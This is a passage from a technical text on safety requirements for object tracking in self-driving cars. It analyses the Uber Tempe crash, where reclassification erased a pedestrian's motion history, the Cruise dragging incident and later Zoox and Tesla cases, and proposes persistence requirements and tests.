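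### Using the counterexamples

The usual response to a failure is to add similar images to the training data. Seshia and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of an object detector for cars by around 10 per cent. They then tried the approach on a whole simulated system, a car that brakes when its network recognises a cow on the road. The original network was 95 per cent accurate, but the search found positions, orientations and colours of the cow that led to a collision.

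After the network was retrained with misclassified images, the car still hit the cow in these configurations, but at a lower speed because the network recognised the cow earlier. Engineers should repeat the search on each retrained network, since it may have new failures. They should also keep some counterexamples out of the training data to test whether the improvement extends beyond the images used for training.

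Some counterexamples require a change outside the perception component. If the pedestrian steps out from behind the van when the car is 8 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s, better detection of visible pedestrians can't prevent the collision, because the car needs 15 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. But the planner can slow the car to 5 m/s near parked vans, which reduces the stopping distance to 5 metres.

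A search may also find scenes that no vehicle could handle, such as a pedestrian who steps out half a metre in front of the bumper. The engineer can exclude these by narrowing the range of a parameter, but each limit becomes an assumption of the safety argument. It should be stated in the written requirement so that an assessor can question whether it holds for real pedestrians.

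## A worked case: persistence requirements applied to the Tempe crash record

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late to stop.

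The crash record comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report includes the software's successive classifications and predictions, so anyone can check persistence requirements against them.

### The last 5.6 seconds

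The table is a shortened version of the NTSB's. "Static" means the software expected the object to stay where it was. The first class came from radar and all the others from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
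| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel at 0.02 seconds, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked only after impact. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

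### What a change of class erased

The software predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to the object and from the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had already detected the object. The goal depended on the object's class, so if the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned the goal of driving along that lane.

When an object's class changed, the software predicted its new path without using its history. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It treated them as static and ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

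This explains the jumps in the table. At 4.2 seconds the software classified Herzberg as a "vehicle" with no movement history, so it predicted that she would stay put. Three tenths of a second later it had a little history to use and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Each further change of class erased her movement history again.

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered about 3.6 metres in the last 2.6 seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A prediction that she would stay where she was therefore placed her outside the car's path.

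### Checking the record against three requirements

#### Continued existence

As far as the record shows, the software met the requirement that a reported object stay on the list. The NTSB found that it tracked Herzberg until the crash. But the published table lists only changes of class or path, so it wouldn't show a detection missing from a single frame. The table also leaves out identifiers. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software treated the lidar detection as a new object, although radar had already detected her. If she received a new identifier at that point, a check based on identifiers would have failed once.

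#### Class stability

The system repeatedly violated the requirement that an object keep its class. Even if "other" counts as "not yet classified", the change from vehicle to other about 3.8 seconds before impact was a violation. A monitor could have raised an alarm then, when the car was still more than 70 metres away.

It is much less clear how anyone would have responded to the alarm. A change of class alone is a poor reason to brake hard, and an engineer reviewing such alarms would probably have tried to improve the classifier. But a person pushing a bicycle is a borderline case, and training can't guarantee that a classifier will label one consistently. If the software had classed Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, it would have satisfied the requirement and kept her tracking history, but it would also have kept predicting that she would drive along the left lane.

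#### Motion history

The software's design violated the requirement that an object's motion history survive a change of class. The violation occurred every time the software reclassified the pedestrian, and it would have occurred for any other reclassified object.

With the notation used for object permanence, an engineer could write it as

□ ∀a@x. ○∀b. ( b = a ⇒ H(b) ≥ H(a) ),

where H(a) is the number of past positions that the prediction software uses for object a. The history may grow or, once it reaches its maximum length, stay the same, but it may not shrink. The formula doesn't mention classes, so it applies whether or not the classifier is right.

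A developer could satisfy the formula by giving an object a new identifier whenever its class changes, since b = a would then be false. The formula therefore needs a second requirement, that an object in nearly the same place keeps its identifier. The log should also include the number of class changes, to rule out a vacuous pass.

### A requirement on the link between perception and prediction

Of these requirements, the one on motion history would have exposed the fault before the crash, the first time anyone tested Uber's software against it. An engineer could do this test without using a camera or driving a car, by taking the recorded track of anything crossing a road, changing its class in one frame, and running the prediction software on both versions of the track. The predicted paths might reasonably differ, because cyclists and pedestrians go to different places. But the estimated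 velocity just after the change should be the same in both, since relabelling an object doesn't stop it moving.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, but test driving hadn't revealed the problem, or at least hadn't led anyone to fix it.

The requirement applies to the link between perception and prediction, not to the classifier. A perception team could deliver a complete object list, with steady identifiers and accurate positions, and the prediction software could still discard the history. Checking only the object list would not reveal this. The contract between the two teams has to state which past positions perception passes on and what prediction must do with them.

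This requirement is easy to write in hindsight, and none of the earlier formulas for object permanence would have caught the fault. But the principle behind it applies beyond Tempe. Reclassifying an object doesn't change where it has been. An engineer could have found the requirement by asking, for each item in a track, which events are allowed to delete it.

### Whether keeping the history would have prevented the crash

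The car had time to act on a better prediction. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation puts the stopping distance within those limits at about 42 metres, so the car could have stopped if it had started braking 2.2 seconds before impact. By then, lidar had been detecting Herzberg for three seconds.

But the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software used a short history and still predicted that Herzberg would follow the lane, because of the goal it had assigned her. A longer record of sideways movement might have outweighed that goal, but the published data don't show whether it would have. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from someone's measured velocity, but only while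 it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to use all of an object's previous positions even when its class changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation, and the new version included other changes. Because the new version recognised her as a pedestrian, the simulation doesn't show how well the preserved history would have worked if the class had kept changing.

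### The other causes of the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the reset rule. She failed to monitor it because her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and didn't look up for about 5 seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

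The NTSB found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The software also suppressed emergency braking for one second, from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If full braking couldn't prevent the crash after the delay, the software didn't brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

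The delay mattered, but probably less than the lost seconds of prediction. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, with the limits then in force, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low thirties. Uber later removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Those changes would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

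Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. Even so, a simple independent safeguard might have prevented the death without any change to the tracking history.

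### A pedestrian beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost track of a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from a law firm and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and recommended assuming that both reports show the company in the most favourable light possible. The table gives the times of the main events relative to the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

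| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The software starts tracking her, with the correct class |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.3 | It classes her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It brakes and steers because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
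| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The second movement resulted from an error in her estimated position. Unstable classification played no part, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software used the latest track to work out where the impact had occurred, but that track was wrong because the taxi's body hid all of her except a raised leg from the lidar. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this.

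A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact.

#### Which requirement covers her

The first loss probably would not have violated the rule that every disappearance needs an occluder. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof, so her box almost certainly overlapped the Nissan's, and the Nissan would have counted as her occluder. A stricter rule would require the tracker to keep hidden people on its list, and the software would have violated it by dropping her track two seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would still have prevented the impact, so an alarm at the first loss would have come more than a second before the last chance to brake in time.

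The tracker requirement itself has a gap. It lets the tracker delete objects that have left the sensors' field of view, including a person lying under the car, where the sensors can't see.

The engineer therefore has to treat the vehicle as an occluder. Someone who disappears into the blind zone under or beside it must stay on the list until a sensor detects them outside that zone or a human confirms that the zone is empty. A time limit would be dangerous because an injured person may not move. The requirement also has to apply to the planner, so that a stationary car doesn't move off while someone in the blind zone is still on the list. Koopman similarly argues that the position of everyone nearby, including anyone possibly under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before it moves.

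The drawback is that a false track could leave an empty taxi blocking a street, which Cruise had already been heavily criticized for. But someone can check a camera remotely. In this case, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already dragging her. A short wait would have given them a chance to stop it.

### Later cases of lost objects

A recall in 2025 concerned much the same blind zone. On 8 May, a person on an electric scooter hit an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, in San Francisco and fell beside it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the vehicle began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. Two weeks later, Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles.

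Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare fault in which a stationary or very slow vehicle may set off while no longer detecting a person lying right next to it. Zoox considers such a loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving, and adds that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. A requirement that a nearby person stays on the list until a sensor detects them somewhere else would cover this fault directly, even if there had been no collision.

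The evidence is less clear for Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating for its performance in poor visibility. The latest stage of the investigation dates to March 2026 (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026). According to NHTSA, the software "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead in several crashes. Investigators would need the recorded tracks to know which happened, and so whether a persistence requirement would have helped.
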